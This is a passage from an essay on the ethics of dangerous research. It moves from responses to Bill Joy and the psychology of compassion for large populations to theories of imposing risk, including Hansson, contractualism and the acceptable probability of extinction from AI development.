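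Brown and Duguid also noted that a warning can prevent what it predicts. In 1798, Thomas Malthus argued that population would outrun food, with 256 times as many people by 2000 but only nine times as much food. The population grew about sixfold, and food production kept up. In *Don't Count Society Out* (2001), the two men added that exaggerating a threat can also do harm. Malthus's forecast helped justify harsh treatment of the poor, and Brown and Duguid feared that overstating the new dangers would lead people to treat civil liberties as expendable.

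Their examples show that society can slow a technology when its effects appear gradually and in public. Nuclear plants take years to build and shoppers can refuse to buy modified maize, but a laboratory's neighbours might not learn about a dangerous virus until it had escaped. Social pressure can also slow the wrong technology, as when opposition to modified crops long delayed the vitamin-enriched rice that Joy had approved of.

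Brown and Duguid argued that no organism can replicate itself without a suitable environment. People can change that environment, for instance with sanitation, and a virus that kills its hosts too efficiently destroys its own means of spreading. Both points are true and useful, but a virus too deadly to last can still kill an enormous number of its first victims. When the myxoma virus reached Australia's wild rabbits in 1950, it killed nearly all those it infected, and milder strains became dominant only afterwards.

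They thought individual refusal by conscientious scientists was weak beside the threat Joy described. That is a fair criticism of his oath, but he had also asked for treaties and inspection, which are social controls of the sort they recommended. They credited him with raising the alarm, which Franck and Snow had both thought was a scientist's duty.

Joy expected molecular assemblers within about twenty years and intelligent robots by 2030. Nobody has built a self-replicating assembler, and no engineered plague has devastated the world. But computers now learn, converse and write software, so his date for intelligent machines looks more reasonable than it did to Brown and Duguid, who thought robots could not "learn in any significant way".

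### Freeman Dyson's defence of open research

Dyson, whose remarks on nuclear weapons Joy had quoted, debated Joy in person and described the debate in *The New York Review of Books* in 2003. The Kurzweil Library's *The Future Needs Us!* (2003) called Dyson's article a "libertarian response". Dyson agreed that biotechnology was dangerous but opposed limits on inquiry. He drew on *Areopagitica*, John Milton's 1644 pamphlet against the licensing of books. Milton accepted that the state might punish a harmful book after it appeared, but he opposed letting officials decide beforehand what people could print. Dyson compared the old fear that books would spread moral corruption to the new fear that research would spread disease. He thought neither fear was unreasonable, but he considered censorship the wrong remedy for both.

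The comparison is useful because censors are bad at predicting which ideas will do harm, and they may abuse their power. But it fails where Joy's argument is strongest, because a country that can survive a wicked book and punish its publisher later may have no chance to correct its mistake after releasing a lethal virus. Milton's principle also protects speech more clearly than experiments. A government can let biologists discuss a virus and still forbid them to make it.

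Dyson still hoped that biotechnology would spread beyond large institutions. In an essay that Afflictor quotes, he imagined it becoming "small and domesticated", as computers had, so that hobbyists could breed new lizards and children could design living toys. He admitted that such games would be "messy and possibly dangerous" and wanted rules to keep children from harming themselves or others. But Joy feared this wide access to biotechnology, and rules written to keep children safe may not stop an adult who is determined to do harm.

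### Koepsell and the experiment on everyone

Joy said more about what scientists should do in future than about blame for what they had done. Koepsell addressed blame in 2009. Like Douglas and Snow, he rejected the idea that science is morally neutral, and he argued that scientists share responsibility when their work makes a catastrophe possible.

Koepsell's main example is smallpox, which had disappeared from nature by the end of the 1970s. The United States and the Soviet Union kept frozen samples, and the Soviet Union turned the virus into a weapon. When the two governments came close to destroying the samples in 1999, some scientists persuaded them not to, partly by arguing that research might help against terrorists who obtained the virus. Koepsell calls this reasoning circular, since terrorists could obtain the virus only because governments had kept it. The officials who ordered the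 weapons surely deserve more blame than the scientists who wanted to study the virus. But the Soviet programme was public knowledge by 1999, so those scientists had been warned.

Koepsell proposed extending the principles of the Belmont Report, an American statement of research ethics from the 1970s. It requires researchers to respect the people they experiment on, aim to do good and protect the vulnerable. Review boards applied these principles to volunteers in a study, but usually not to outsiders whom the results might kill. Koepsell argued that "we are all human subjects of certain inquiries", so a scientist whose work could endanger humanity should apply the principles to everyone.

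He also rejected as a fallacy the excuse that somebody will eventually make a dangerous discovery, which is related to the replaceability argument. Given unlimited time, he argued, it would justify any research. He instead offered a rough calculation in which a scientist may go ahead if the likelihood that others will discover and use the thing, plus the benefit of studying it now, is greater than the risk. He scored each out of about 100. For ice-nine, a fictional form of water that freezes every ocean it touches, he put the likelihood at 99, the benefit at 0 and the risk at 100, so the research is wrong. For smallpox, his figures were 70, 10 and 90, so that research is also wrong.

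The calculation could permit research that protects nobody, merely because someone else would probably do it. This would happen if the likelihood were 95, the benefit 0 and the risk 90. Koepsell could fix this by multiplying the likelihood by the benefit, since a defence is valuable only if the threat appears. With the likelihood as a fraction, ice-nine would then score 0 against a risk of 100, and smallpox 7 against 90. Both verdicts would stay the same, and a project with no benefit could never pass. But the scores would still be guesses made by the scientist who wants to do the experiment.

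Koepsell wanted to make ethics training a condition of public grants, and to hold scientists legally responsible if their recklessness or negligence led to disaster. He did not want officials to police what scientists think about. The training might help scientists who have never considered the risks, but the threat of punishment means little if the disaster leaves no one to enforce it. His extension of the Belmont principles also leaves out consent, a central part of respect for persons. Medical researchers must normally get people's consent before experimenting on them, and he does not explain how a scientist could get it from all of humanity.

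## Whether compassion extends to whole populations: research since the 1990s

Bill Joy and the Dalai Lama both relied on people's capacity to care about others, but neither showed that anyone can feel compassion for several billion people at once. Psychologists have since tried to find out how far compassion extends.

### What compassion judges

In *Compassion & terror*, a lecture given in April 2002, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum argued that compassion is more than a warm feeling because it contains judgments. Someone who feels compassion thinks that another person is in serious trouble, that he does not deserve it (or deserves less of it), and that he matters to her own goals and projects. This last judgment need not be selfish, since a child matters to her father's goals without being a means to them. Aristotle and Rousseau also included the thought that the same misfortune could happen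 to oneself. Nussbaum agreed that this thought helps people see how bad a situation is, but didn't think compassion requires it, since people feel compassion for animals very unlike themselves.

The person who feels compassion judges how serious the trouble is, and the sufferer may disagree. Adam Smith, the eighteenth-century philosopher and economist, noted that we pity people who have lost their powers of thought even if they seem happy. We could therefore feel compassion for the docile, drugged population that Hans Jonas worried about, although nobody in it would complain. Compassion is harder to extend to people whom extinction prevents from being born, because they are never in any trouble. It applies better to people born after a permanent loss of control, because they will exist, even though no one can yet say who they are.

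People can blame a whole group for what some of its members did, even though the group includes newborn babies, who have done nothing to deserve death. Someone who thinks of "humanity" as the species that wages wars and destroys forests may feel that it deserves to die out. Nussbaum also observes that people tend to see any group that threatens them as deserving its misfortunes, so an engineer who believes she is racing a hostile country may find it hard to pity its people.

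The judgment that others matter to one's own life is the one people most often fail to make. Nussbaum quotes Smith's story of a humane European who hears that an earthquake has swallowed China. He expresses his sorrow, reflects on how precarious life is, and goes back to his business. He would lie awake if he expected to lose his little finger tomorrow, but he sleeps soundly despite the ruin of 100 million people he has never seen. Nussbaum thinks a vivid story can make someone care about strangers for a while, but that the concern soon fades unless those strangers have some continuing place in that person's life.

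Smith then asked whether the same man would sacrifice the 100 million people to save his finger, and thought he would be horrified by the idea. Smith believed that conscience would stop him, because his compassion for them is far too weak to do so. This second case is much closer to a builder's. Her duty is to avoid endangering humanity for her own advantage, not to grieve for it, and she may be able to fulfill that duty while feeling rather little.

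The Stoics, and later Kant, wanted to base our treatment of strangers on respect for the equal dignity of every human being, which does not vary with distance or with how moving someone's story is. Nussbaum sees the appeal of this view but has two worries. If misfortune can't damage a person's dignity, as the Stoics held, it is hard to explain why beating a slave is wrong. And impartial concern may be too weak to motivate anyone to act. The emperor Marcus Aurelius trained himself to give up his partial attachments, and ended up comparing life to a puppet show. She concludes that we should keep compassion but educate it and hold it "within the limits of respect".

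Her first worry applies less to Kant, as she says, because he thought people also need health and money to be happy. It hardly applies to extinction, which would destroy the people who have the dignity. A builder who respects other people has a plain reason not to risk killing them. Nussbaum's worry about motivation is the more serious one here, and it is partly a question for experiments. (Some recent critics have the opposite worry, that wholly impartial compassion would itself endanger humanity.)

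### One named child or many hungry ones

Most of the experiments use charity appeals. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007), in *Sympathy and callousness*, paid people $5 to complete a survey and then invited them to give some of it to a charity that feeds hungry children. Some read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, while others read statistics about the millions of Africans who were short of food. In one experiment, people gave an average of $2.38 after reading about Rokia, $1.14 after reading the statistics, and $1.43 after reading both.

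Psychologists call the preference for helping a particular, known person over statistical victims the identifiable victim effect. Small and her colleagues found that people who were taught about the effect gave less to an identified child and no more to statistical victims, which made their giving more consistent but less generous overall.

If the effect is real, the researcher with the cure would feel more sympathy for her patients, whose names and faces she knows, than for the people she endangers, whom she knows only as a number. Her sympathy would pull her towards going ahead even if that number were much larger.

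But the effect may be very small or may not exist. Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024), in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, repeated the work of Small and her colleagues and found no effect. Their best estimate was that identifying the victim explained none of the variation in people's responses, and the upper end of their 95% confidence interval was 0.3%. If there was no gap between the two kinds of giving, the discouraging result about teaching people to close it also matters much less.

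Kogut and Ritov (2005), in *The "identified victim" effect*, reported that identifying a victim increases giving only when there is a single victim, and that empathic emotions drive the increase. Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect*, repeated one of their experiments in a preregistered online study of 2,003 Americans. Participants were no more willing to contribute to a single identified victim than to a single unidentified one.

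These results should have been less surprising, because in 2016 Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley had pooled the earlier experiments and found an average correlation of only 0.05 between identifying a victim and helping, or 0.25 per cent of the variation. Yet in April 2026 Raiyan's *Narrative over Numbers*, a paper on whether language models also favour identified victims, still described the effect as one of the most robust findings in moral psychology. Appeals with a photograph of one child may still work better in some settings, but the experiments no longer support a general claim that people care about individuals and are indifferent to statistics.

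### Does compassion shrink as numbers grow?

Even if names and faces make little difference, compassion might still weaken as the number of victims grows. In *Compassion Fade* (2014), Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues used the title phrase for a decline in both feeling and helping. They measured people's feelings through self-reports and bodily responses, and concluded that the decline may begin with the second endangered child. In one of their studies, describing several children as a single unit reversed it. Perhaps "humanity" could work the same way, by giving people one thing to care about instead of billions, but that is speculation.

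Västfjäll and his colleagues treated compassion as a mainly pleasant feeling that draws people towards someone in need, but they expected distress to rise with the number of victims. A donor who gets less of a warm glow from helping one child among many may be just as sorry about the children, or sorrier. So compassion in their sense could fade without any loss of compassion in the sense of concern at another's suffering.

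Other psychologists suspected that people could feel more compassion for large groups but stop themselves. In *Escaping Affect*, Cameron and Payne (2011) first asked 61 students how costly it would be to help children in Darfur, a region of Sudan at war. On a seven-point scale, the students rated the cost at 3.3 for one child and 4.5 for eight. If people expect compassion for eight children to be costly, they have a motive to avoid feeling it.

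To test this, Cameron and Payne showed 120 students photographs of either one child or eight, with names and ages, and told half of them that they would later have to say how much they would donate. Students who had heard nothing about donating felt more compassion for eight children than for one. Those who expected the question felt slightly less for the eight, but this difference could easily have been due to chance.

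In a second experiment, 60 students moved a slider to show how upset they felt from moment to moment. Those who scored as good at controlling their emotions on a questionnaire were less upset by larger groups, while the others showed no clear difference. The skilled students' distress at several children stayed low from the start, which suggests that they prevented it rather than suppressing it after it arose. In the last experiment, Cameron and Payne told some of 112 students to stay detached and others to let themselves feel. The detached students were less upset about eight children than about one, while the number of children made no significant difference to how upset the rest were.

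This explanation is hopeful, because people who suppress a feeling might be able to stop. It would also be worrying for builders, because an engineer who felt too much might have to give up her career, while a student stood to lose only a few dollars.

The best-known of these experiments also failed to replicate. Hagman, Tinghög and colleagues (2022), in *Motivated Down-Regulation of Emotion and Compassion Collapse Revisited*, repeated the first one online with 1,177 Americans, about ten times the original sample. People felt more compassion for eight children than for one, whether or not they had been warned about a donation, and their mood also fell further after seeing eight. The difference in compassion was small and did not lead to significantly larger donations.

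Hagman and his colleagues also found a weakness in the original design. About 59% of the people who had been told nothing about donating expected to be asked anyway, presumably because the photographs looked like a charity advertisement. But when the team grouped people by what they had expected, they still found no suppression, and those who expected to be asked felt more compassion. Two members of the team, Slovic and Västfjäll, had long favoured the rival explanation that our capacity to feel for large groups is limited. The result gives that explanation little support, since compassion rose with the number of children. Suppression remains possible, because the team did not repeat the other two experiments.

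This research does not show that compassion grows in proportion to the number of victims. Seven-point scales could not have recorded eight times as much feeling for eight children, and it is hard to believe that anyone feels a billion times more for 8 billion people than for eight. But the stronger claim, that feeling reliably falls as the number of victims rises, has become doubtful. A builder who cares about one stranger probably cares at least as much about all strangers together, though not in proportion to their number.

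### How ordinary people judge extinction

The philosopher Derek Parfit devised a more direct way to ask about human extinction than appeals for a few children. He imagined peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He predicted that most people would see a greater difference between peace and the war with survivors than between the two wars. He thought the difference between the two wars was greater, because only extinction ends the human future.

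In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) put a version of this to 1,251 British people. They replaced the wars with unspecified catastrophes and lowered the lesser death toll to 80% so that recovery would seem more plausible. Most people ranked no catastrophe as best and extinction as worst. Of those who did, only 23% thought the difference between 80% and 100% dying was greater than the difference between no catastrophe and 80% dying. Schubert and his colleagues described this answer as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

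The share varied greatly with the description. Other participants read about zebras instead of people, or about a catastrophe that sterilised people instead of killing them. Some read a reminder that survivors could recover and have a long future, and others read that this future would be free of war, crime and sadness. The researchers then repeated the study with 855 Americans.

| Version of the question | British people who found extinction uniquely bad | Americans who did |
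|---|---|---|
| People die | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile | 47% | 29% |
| People die, with a reminder of the long-term future | 50% | 39% |
| People die, and survivors' descendants reach a utopia | 77% | 67% |

All of these increases were statistically significant except the American one for sterilisation. Among Oxford students, the share rose from 37% in the plain version to 77% in the utopian one.

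Schubert and his colleagues concluded that people feel so strongly for the victims that they focus on the immediate deaths and neglect what follows. If so, compassion leads people to overlook the future that is lost with the victims. This explanation fits the results, but the researchers inferred the feeling from people's answers rather than measuring it. Reminding people about the future also came close to telling them what to consider, so the reminder may have made them think harder or may simply have suggested the answer.

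The common answer isn't necessarily a mistake. On the equivalence view, extinction is bad only because of how it happens. Someone who holds this view should find the first 80% of deaths worse than the last 20%, because there are four times as many. In a separate sample of 183 Americans, 78% called extinction bad, and most felt strongly that people should prevent it.

In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) studied how concern about extinction compares with other concerns. About two-thirds of participants in two American surveys and 70% in a Chinese one said that extinction within the next century would be bad, while between 6% and 9% said it would be good. The median American put its chance at 5%, but thought the chance would have to reach 30% before preventing extinction became society's highest priority.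 For the median Chinese participant, the figures were 15% and 40%.

The answers were not very consistent. When the researchers asked Americans about extinction by itself, 63% agreed that reducing the risk should be the very highest priority. But another group, asked to rank eight issues, put extinction sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of transport and car crashes.

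The median American estimate implies 400 million expected deaths, or 4 million a year if spread over a century. Road crashes kill about 1.2 million people a year worldwide, so ranking extinction above them is consistent with these figures. The comparison with healthcare is harder because it depends on how much good additional money would do for each. Most people believed that society could reduce the risk of extinction, but Coleman and his colleagues didn't ask in detail by how much.

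The researchers then tried to change people's priorities. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, half first considered a threat to a city of a million people, to make the scale of extinction more obvious. This led them to make extinction the top priority at a 9.5% chance instead of 20%, but they gave it no more weight when comparing it with particular issues. In another experiment with 568 people, some took a 10 to 15 minute course in multiplying probabilities by consequences. Their priorities did not change either, and their median estimate of the risk was lower, at 5% instead of 12%.

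A short lesson in expected deaths does little by itself to make people treat a remote disaster as urgent, perhaps because they care more about those who are suffering now. Coleman and his colleagues did not test that explanation thoroughly. They finished their surveys by March 2024, and opinion may have changed since.

### Bloom and Roeser on feeling as a guide

If feelings respond so poorly to scale, builders might do better to ignore them. The psychologist Paul Bloom argued for part of this conclusion in *Against Empathy* (2016). He compared empathy to a spotlight because it picks out particular people and leaves out everyone else. We usually feel it for people who are nearby, attractive or like ourselves, and we cannot feel it for a statistic. If a vaccine makes one girl gravely ill, for example, we feel for her and her parents, but not for the dozen other children who would die if vaccinations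 stopped, because nobody can say which children they would be.

Bloom drew on an experiment by the psychologist Daniel Batson and his colleagues. They told people about Sheri, a ten-year-old with a fatal illness who was waiting for a treatment to ease her pain, and offered them the chance to move her up the list, ahead of children with a stronger claim. About a third of the people asked to stay objective moved her up, compared with about three-quarters of those who imagined how she felt.

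He recommended combining careful reasoning with compassion instead, by which he meant caring about people without sharing their pain. He cited work by the neuroscientist Tania Singer, who found that training in empathy left people distressed by films of suffering, while training in compassion made them feel warmer and more positive. That is a good reason to want compassionate doctors, since they have to keep working among people in pain.

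It is less clear that compassion solves the problem of numbers. Critics have complained that Bloom never gives "compassion" a fixed meaning. Nussbaum's analysis suggests that compassion is also selective, since people feel it for those who already matter to them. The evidence for the identifiable victim effect, on which Bloom partly relied, has also weakened, but his basic point doesn't need it. Nobody can share the feelings of 8 billion people, or of anyone who will be born in 2300, so a duty to them can't depend on doing so.

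Sabine Roeser, a Dutch philosopher of technology, came to nearly the opposite conclusion about engineers. In *Emotional Engineers* (2012), she rejected the ideal of the engineer as an unemotional calculator. Engineers are present when a technology begins, so they can influence its dangers more directly than anyone else. She argued that they should therefore cultivate moral emotions such as sympathy, indignation and a feeling of responsibility, and reflect on them as part of their work.

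Like Nussbaum, Roeser holds that emotions contain judgments of value. A calculation of expected deaths leaves out who would bear the risk, who would profit and whether the arrangement is fair. An engineer may first notice these things as unease. For example, two designs for a chemical plant might each carry an expected toll of one death, but one spreads the danger over a whole country and the other concentrates it on a poor village next to the plant. The calculation gives the same result for both designs, but someone who imagines living in the village will probably not see them as equal.

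Roeser accepts that emotions can mislead, as eyesight can, and that people should check them against facts, reasons and other people's feelings. But her view is hard to apply to the largest dangers, because that is where emotions are hardest to check. Engineers may feel calm only because they are used to their work, or feel dread only because of films they have watched.

Bloom and Roeser disagree less than their titles suggest. Bloom criticizes sharing another person's feelings, while most of the emotions Roeser defends involve caring about other people or about justice. Both want decisions to involve reasoning as well as concern. Bloom could accept unease as a reason to recheck a calculation, and Roeser could agree that picturing one sick child is a poor way to choose between two vaccines.

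Roeser and Bloom disagree about cases where a feeling and a calculation still conflict after someone has examined both. Roeser thinks the engineer may have noticed, through the feeling, something that can't be expressed in numbers, so she should give it weight. Bloom would suspect that the feeling comes from empathy's spotlight again. The better answer probably depends on whether she can say what the feeling is about. If the villagers' case troubles her because they bear the danger and get none of the profit, she has a reason she can give to colleagues who don't share her unease. If she can find no such reason, and the feeling disappears when she pictures someone else, Bloom's suspicion is fair.

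### From donors to builders

None of these experiments tested people deciding whether to continue dangerous work. The participants were mostly students and members of the public who rated their feelings, gave away a few dollars or answered questions about imaginary catastrophes. Someone who gives little to charity might still refuse to put strangers in danger, as Smith thought his European would, and someone who gives generously to hungry children may be careless in a laboratory.

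Schubert and his colleagues came closest to studying professionals when they surveyed 71 people devoted to reducing existential risk. Of the 28 who ranked the outcomes as expected, 24 found extinction uniquely bad even in the plain version. The researchers suggested that this belief may be an important motive for such work. But they recruited through an effective altruism newsletter and similar groups, and kept only people who named existential risk as their most important cause. Such people would probably give that answer whether the belief led them to the cause or they adopted it afterwards. They had also chosen to reduce the danger, so we can learn little from them about people whose work might increase it.

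There is little evidence that thinking in technical terms keeps engineers from feeling anything for the people their work might kill. If it did, Roeser's advice would be urgent. In their last experiment, Cameron and Payne told the detached group to think about the children objectively, "in terms of the technical aspects", which is how a good engineer learns to think about most things. But among students who saw eight children, those told to stay detached were not significantly less upset than those told to feel. An engineer may also think about a reactor in technical terms because she cares about the people who live beside it.

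## Risking other people's lives without their agreement: the debate since 2003

An engineer who cares about the people living beside her reactor still has to decide how much danger she may put them in, and they may never have agreed to any. Moral theory gives her little help, because philosophers developed the main theories by thinking about acts with known results, such as killing one person to save five. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, Sven Ove Hansson (2004) argued that all of these theories have difficulty with acts that create only a chance of harm.

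In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick asked whether people's right not to be killed also gives them a right against even a slight chance of being killed. If it does, nobody may drive where other people live, and if it doesn't, there must be some probability, perhaps one in a million, below which the right no longer applies. Nozick thought that defenders of rights would struggle to justify such a minimum, because they recognise none for small harms and hold that stealing even a pin violates its owner's rights. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, looks for the solution in the nature of risk instead of the nature of rights, and distinguishes how probable a harm is from whether it would be normal. This may explain why a careful driver wrongs nobody, since careful driving doesn't normally kill anyone. The distinction is less help with a new technology,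 because nobody yet knows what normally happens when people build it.

Adding up expected deaths avoids this problem but creates others. Hansson imagines a gas leak in a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only competent repairman, who would have a 90% chance of dying, or release the gas and give each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.1% chance of dying. Sending the repairman leads to fewer expected deaths, 0.9 rather than 10. Hansson thinks a rational manager could still refuse to send him, because it would be unfair to put so much danger on one man. Adding up in this way also means that a large enough benefit for some people can justify any risk to others.

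The usual practical defence of judging risks by expected deaths also fails for the largest dangers. If compulsory seat belts cut expected road deaths from 400 a year to 300, about 100 fewer people will die each year, because luck averages out over many accidents. It can't average out over an event that happens at most once, such as a nuclear war that ends civilisation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on risk adds that this method leaves no room for special caution about disasters. Someone might reasonably prefer a 1 in 1,000 chance that one person dies to a 1 in 100,000 chance that fifty people do, although the first option has twice the expected deaths.

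Requiring everyone's consent would protect the repairman, but it would also give each person a veto. Anyone could stop a neighbor from driving through town or heating a house with coal, and the result would be what Hansson calls "a society of stalemates". Asking what people would agree to in an imaginary fair bargain doesn't settle the matter either, since theorists disagree about how the bargainers would treat risk. John Rawls thought they would make the worst position in society as good as possible, while John Harsanyi thought they would choose the highest expected benefit.

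### A fair exchange of risks

Hansson starts from the premise that people have a right not to be put at risk by others, and asks when other considerations may override it. He rejects the rule that a risk is acceptable if its total benefits outweigh it, because that rule lets us endanger one person for another's benefit. But requiring each risk to benefit the person it endangers would stop nearly all traffic, since people's driving doesn't benefit the strangers they put at risk.

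Hansson's solution is to let people exchange risks. Strangers and I are all better off if we may drive near one another. The risks can be of different kinds. A factory beside my house may make something that only you use, while one beside yours makes something that only I use. To show that the exchange must also be fair, Hansson imagines a society in which a lower class does all the dangerous work and is only marginally better off than it would be outside society. He concludes that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable only as part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage.

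A builder therefore has to give sufficient reasons for exposing a particular person, whom Hansson calls Ms. Smith, to risk. It isn't enough to show that the world as a whole would gain.

Two drivers endanger each other about equally, but if an AI laboratory's technology could kill everyone, most people couldn't impose a comparable danger on the laboratory. The laboratory could answer that they get medicines and useful software in exchange. In Hansson's view, those benefits could justify the risk if everyone received a fair share, but at present they would not. A farmer without electricity would bear the same risk of extinction as the laboratory's shareholders but receive a tiny part of the gain.

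*Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* notes that compensation is often part of the justification for permitting dangerous activities. When a driver kills a pedestrian, an insurer can pay the family. Extinction would leave no family, insurer or court. The builder could pay everyone in advance, perhaps with a share of the profits, and this might make a very small risk fair. But it would be an odd bargain for people who would rather refuse both the money and the risk.

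Hansson's rule therefore doesn't forbid every risk of extinction. It could allow a technology that greatly helped everybody but had a one-in-a-billion chance of causing extinction. But a system of exchange is fair to someone who does badly in one exchange partly because she can expect to do better in others, which requires the system to continue. Hansson called his rule preliminary. Its weak point is the word "equitable", which he leaves for others to define.

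### Judging a gamble before or after it

Contractualism offers another way to protect individuals from being outweighed by the combined interests of others. In the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon's version, an act is right if it follows a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. People may object only on their own behalf, so we can't add their objections together. On this view, if we must choose between saving Ann's life and sparing other people a mild headache, we should save Ann, however many people would get headaches.

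*Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) sets out a dilemma that risk creates for this theory. If people may object on the basis of actual outcomes, most public policy becomes hard to justify, because someone usually gets hurt. If they may object only on the basis of their expected outcomes, contractualism starts to look like ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Fried (2015) is more critical in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, concluding that many of the proposed principles in effect add up gains and losses across people, and that the rest would rule out all action if we applied them to everyday risks.

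Johann Frick accepts the second option and judges a risk by each person's prospects beforehand, or "ex ante". Rüger (2018) explains the view in *On Ex Ante Contractualism* with Frick's example. A virus will kill a million children unless we choose one of three vaccines. Vaccine 1 saves every child but leaves each with one paralysed leg. Vaccine 2 gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death. Vaccine 3 saves 999,000 children unharmed but is certain to fail for 1,000 whom we can already name.

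Frick chooses Vaccine 2 because, before the vaccination, no child can complain of anything worse than a 0.1% chance of death. Vaccine 3 comes last because it leaves the named children to certain death. Someone who judges "ex post", by the harm that the losers end up suffering, chooses Vaccine 1, because some children will almost certainly die under Vaccine 2, and a dying child has a stronger complaint than a child with a paralysed leg.

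Frick defends his choice by asking what we would do if Ann were the only child. Suppose full health is worth 10 to her, life with a paralysed leg 8, and death 0. Vaccine 1 then gives her 8 and Vaccine 2 an expected 9.99, so anyone who cared only about Ann would choose Vaccine 2. The same reasoning applies to every other child. If one of them dies, we can honestly say we did what was best for that child given what we knew at the time.

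Rüger finds this argument seductive but rejects it because of another case. A villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes. We must choose whether he shoots at the one box made of ordinary glass, killing Zeta, the woman inside, or at the other 25, whose heavier glass will leave the occupants slightly but permanently disfigured, each with a score of 9.5 out of 10. If we can see Zeta, any contractualist will save her. But suppose the only change is that the boxes are opaque and we don't know who is in the weak one. Each hostage's expected score is then 9.62 if the villain shoots at the weak box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others, so on Frick's view we should let someone die to spare 25 people a minor injury.

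Large numbers are a problem for Frick's theory too. He would rescue Jones, a trapped miner facing certain death, instead of using the money to cut the risk of death for 100 future miners from 3% to 1%, although the safety work would save two lives on average. But if there were 1,000 future miners and 20 expected deaths, he admits that his theory goes too far and must be combined with a principle about the total loss of life. Rüger replies that Frick's opponents can use the same principle. Rüger would judge a risk by the harm to whoever loses and by how likely it is that someone will lose.

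Neither side has clearly won. Scanlon first judged harms ex post but later changed his position, crediting Frick. Suikkanen would count both the harms people suffer and the risks they live under. This seems sensible, since people have reason to object to both.

### When everyone would die together

Under Vaccine 2, each child's chance of dying is 0.1%, while the chance that at least one child dies is practically 100%. Frick and his critics disagree because those two numbers are so far apart. The two numbers are the same for a technology that will kill either everyone or no one. If the chance of disaster is 0.1%, that is both each person's chance of dying and the chance that anyone dies. No one is in Zeta's position, with an identity we might or might not know. Frick's method and Rüger's then give everybody the same complaint.

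Not every contractualist agrees. On the ex post view, as Zameska describes it, an outcome counts at its full value however improbable it is. Taken strictly, this means treating even a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone like a certainty. No builder could justify imposing that chance, and drivers would also find it hard to justify the risk they impose on others.

Where the two methods agree, they protect humanity less than one might expect. Neither lets us add up complaints, so a one-in-a-million risk to 8 billion people counts only as a small complaint that 8 billion people share. Road traffic exposes the average American to about the same chance of death every three days. If the technology gave each person a substantial benefit, nobody could object very strongly, even though the expected toll is 8,000 deaths. At a risk of 10%, however, each person's complaint is so serious that we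 don't need to add it to anyone else's.

Contractualism might even strongly support the researcher with the cure. She would give every healthy person a 0.1% chance of death, but she offers each dying patient a 90% chance of rescue. If we compare claims as Frick does with Jones, the patient has by far the strongest claim, and the researcher should continue. The strict ex post view leads to the opposite answer, because both sides then have complaints about death at full strength, and Scanlon lets the greater number break the tie. A healthy person could also object that the researcher would endanger her by continuing, but would only fail to help the patient by stopping.

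Contractualism also has difficulty accounting for the people whom extinction would prevent from existing. Beard and Kaczmarek (2020), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, explain that for Scanlon, whether a principle is justified depends only on individuals' own reasons for objecting to it and its alternatives. The value of future lives can therefore count only through some interest that future people have, and it is hard to see what interest someone who never exists could have. So a contractualist's case against risking extinction has to rest mainly on the people who would be killed.

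### The Faust parameter

Häggström's 2025 paper applies the ethics of risk to AI companies. The taxi driver in his example would be wrong to jump the opening bridge, but Häggström doesn't demand zero risk. He would not object to a manoeuvre with one chance in 10³⁰ of a fatal crash. He suggests that crossing a street is more likely than that to start a chain of events ending in global catastrophe, since wrong turns and chance meetings in Sarajevo in 1914 led to the First World War.

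There must then be some highest probability of extinction that is acceptable in exchange for advanced AI. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed in 2023 that this limit was a matter of individual judgement. He called it the Faust parameter, after the scholar who sold his soul for knowledge, and put his own at 2%. According to Häggström, Aaronson reasons that many other things threaten to destroy us anyway, and that the hope of AI saving us from them is worth a 2% risk. Häggström says only that his own limit is far above 10⁻³⁰ and far below the current risk, which he puts well into double-digit percentages.

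A 2% risk to everyone alive means 160 million expected deaths, around twice the number who died in the Second World War, while a one-in-a-million risk means 8,000. Aaronson's 2% is also double the taxi driver's 1% risk. Hansson reports that the most common proposals for a negligible risk of death are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million, and that few go above 1 in 10,000. Aaronson's figure is 200 times 1 in 10,000. He could fairly reply that those limits are for ordinary hazards, very few of which might also save humanity.

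Häggström warns against allowing the full 2% for every new AI model. If each release carried an independent 2% risk, humanity's chance of surviving *n* releases would be 0.98ⁿ, which is 50.3% after 34 releases and 49.3% after 35. Extinction would by then be more likely than not. To keep the total at 2% over 35 releases, each could carry a risk of only about 0.06%. Aaronson meant his number to cover continued AI development as a whole, so Häggström's warning is an objection only to misusing it.

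*On extinction risk over time and AI*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, goes much further and argues that people must stop taking risks of extinction now. It reasons that if such a risk is reasonable once, it will seem reasonable again, and people will go on taking such risks until one of them causes extinction. The essay compares this to playing Russian roulette a hundred times for a million dollars a round. With one bullet in six chambers, the player has about one chance in 83 million of surviving. The essay allows exceptions for an AI that would lower the overall risk of extinction and for cases where the alternative is even worse than extinction, such as a permanent world tyranny.

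The argument is a good warning against making a habit of such gambles, but it doesn't prove that we must stop now. Someone who takes a 1% risk and then halves the risk each time will never exceed a total risk of 2%. A commenter on the essay also made the good point that success with AI might bring lasting safety and so end the series of gambles.

The assumption that the risks are independent is also doubtful. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the method of training AI models has a fatal flaw that would appear in any powerful model. Then the models would all be safe or all be dangerous, and releasing 35 of them would be about as risky as releasing one. But later models are more capable, so they may well be riskier than earlier ones.

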